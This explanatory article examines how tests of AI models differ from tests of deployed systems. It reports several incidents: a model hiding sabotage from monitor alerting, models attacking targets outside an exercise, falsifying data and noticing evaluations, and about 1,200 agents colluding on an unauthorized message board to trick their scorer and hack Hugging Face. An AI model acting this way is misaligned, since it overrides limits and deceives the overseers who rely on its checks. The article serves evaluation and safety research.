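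The same model can have very different limits across one company's products, so a single test result may not describe its behavior in all of them. Under its standard safeguards, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of a security flaw, but it completed 92% for organizations in Daybreak Blue, the company's program for vetted cyber defenders.

### Replaying 54,218 coding tasks

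OpenAI comes closest to testing a complete agent on realistic work with a simulation based on its employees' past Codex conversations. For each of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI removed the last turn of the conversation and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one. Both used the production scaffold and system prompt, while a language model simulated the tool responses.

A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to be chance, and the inputs are much more realistic than invented ones. But several models generated the original conversations, so the test measures how Astra continues their work. It can't show whether Astra's own small errors would build up over a whole task.

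The simulated tools weren't perfect either. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

The flag counts also depend on how well the monitor works with each model. The monitor uses the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter than Sol's and to contain less evidence of misbehavior. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor catching a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior. This would explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehavior at less than half the rate it caught Sol's.

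### From a detected problem to a person who acts

OpenAI also tested its monitors against deliberate evasion. It told Astra to sabotage a simulated company service while doing a normal coding task, and to hide the sabotage. Astra almost never evaded a specialized monitor that received its reasoning and all its actions. The production system also assigns each problem a priority, and pages the security team only for the highest one. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage from getting that priority. So a monitor can pass a detection test while the system around it fails to alert anyone quickly.

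When OpenAI's monitor detects misaligned behavior in a customer's product, what it can do depends on how the product connects to the model. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause a conversation, though harm may occur first. For some requests through one programming interface, it can send an alert but can't link the requests into a full record or stop them automatically. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to Astra in an older interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. A shop that relied on the monitor would have to check which interface its scaffold uses.

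OpenAI reports the combined performance of the two filters that look for requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The first is a fast classifier that picks out relevant conversations, and the second is a reasoning model that decides whether to block the response. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals on biology separately from these filters to make the failures of the refusals and the filters less correlated, though only testing them together could show how well that works.

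### When a refusal hides an ability

Safeguards make capability tests less accurate because a model may refuse questions it could answer. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra answered 63% correctly, well below the experts' 80%, but its score rises to 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Its actual knowledge could be anywhere between 63% and 90%, so OpenAI uses the higher figure when it decides which safeguards the model needs. The lower figure is closer to what a user would get from the model, even before any filter is applied.

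Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested such a version of Astra alongside two configurations with safeguards. The helpful-only version shows what someone might achieve after bypassing the refusals, while the other two give evidence of how hard the refusals are to bypass. A developer needs both results and can't infer either from the other.

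Testing a model without a scaffold can cause the opposite error, making the model look weaker than the agents people will build with it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that tests of models in isolation materially understate cyber risk for this reason. Booz Allen has an interest in that conclusion because it sells cyber defense, but OpenAI also calls its own capability results a lower bound, partly because a different scaffold might improve them. A test of a bare model can therefore understate what a skilled attacker could do with it, even when it overstates what an ordinary customer could do through the product.

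### Twelve attacks on a simulated company

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, reported a capability test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. AISI ran three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with reviewed security and no deliberately planted way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least about 78%, but only on this network.

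As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states, the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public deployment. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The risk from a deployed model depends on a chain of conditional rates:

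P(successful attack) = P(someone tries) × P(they get past the safeguards) × P(the model breaks in) × P(defenders don't stop it in time).

AISI's test puts the third factor close to 1 for a network like Zero Energy without defenders. This is valuable because it shows that a company can no longer count on the model's lack of skill and has to rely on the other factors. But the test doesn't measure the other factors, and they may affect the third. An attacker who has to disguise or split up a task to get past the safeguards may get less effective help than AISI did.

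AISI also assesses safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists safeguard assessments, along with benchmarks and simulated networks, as part of AISI's work on an earlier model. When anyone can download a model's weights, a capability test is much closer to a test of real use, because users can run the model without the developer's filters.

### Different answers about the same model

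Outside tests can also show how narrow a developer's reassuring result is. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting but unauthorized target nearby. Astra never attacked it, whereas Sol did in 55.4% of runs. AISI ran a similar test, described in OpenAI's card, in which Astra appeared to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra acted outside the exercise, including by attacking outside software projects. Everything was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

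This happened in only 2 of 500 runs when AISI made the instructions to stay off the internet more explicit. That small change to the prompt reduced the rate by a factor of 30. If AISI had tested only the explicit instructions, its result would have been close to OpenAI's result of zero.

Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. The evaluation group Apollo Research had the same difficulty with a different test. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol, but at one reasoning setting it mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Testing the complete product wouldn't remove this problem if the agent could still tell it was in a test.

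### About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes

All these tests measure one agent at a time, or one agent with helpers it controls. They can miss what separate agents do together, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had its own sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and worked together for days to trick the program that scored them. Their actions included hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

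The full report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluation group. Greenblatt was one of three investigators who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The agents shared what they learned, so a test of one agent without access to the others' messages would not have measured what the group could do. The sharing also meant that the 1,200 runs were no longer independent tests.

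Based on tests after the incident, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented it. That may be right, but the claim concerns a different configuration from the one involved in the incident. An evaluation run without safeguards can itself do damage if it reaches real networks. AISI had a related experience in its own cyber testing, with the developers' filters deliberately disabled and internet access allowed. It stresses that the tested configurations are not commercially available.

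OpenAI has since built a test in which one agent finds a message board with improper instructions. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. Because the messages are fixed in advance, the test measures how an agent reacts to other agents, not how a group develops a plan. OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements cover messages between agents working for the same user in one Codex scaffold, which it noticed in internal testing.

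### Reviews of a company's safeguards

Some outside reviews assess a broader claim than any single test can support. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, taking into account the company's monitoring and security. Its evidence included Anthropic's system card, outside research, confidential material from Anthropic and an estimate of the model's time horizon that METR had not made for the review. Reviewers who combine such evidence must judge how a result about the model alone bears on a claim about the model and its safeguards together.

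METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assesses risk at the company level, covering agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI run internally. This suits risks that depend on a company's monitoring and access controls as well as on its models, but the refund shop can't use such a report to determine whether its own agent is safe.

### Rules for models, systems and hiring tools

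The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose models and AI systems. A company that provides a general-purpose model must document it and give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests.

The Act's main testing duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The provider must test the system against measures suited to its intended purpose, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A developer can't meet these duties with the model's test results alone. But the refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so these rules wouldn't require anyone to test the assembled agent.

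The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops voluntary standards. Some of its testing covers models, as in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But its January 2026 request for public comments on agent security focused on risks that arise from combining a model's output with other software, which makes the combined system the relevant unit to evaluate.

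New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools addresses a single component of a selection process. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, comparing each group with the one selected most often. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that uses two tools in a row could publish a ratio for each without publishing the lower ratio they produce together.

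The city's rules also apply only to tools that replace human judgment or carry more weight than any other factor, so a score that is one of several equal factors may need no audit. An auditor may pool records from several employers, which may have screened applicants differently beforehand.
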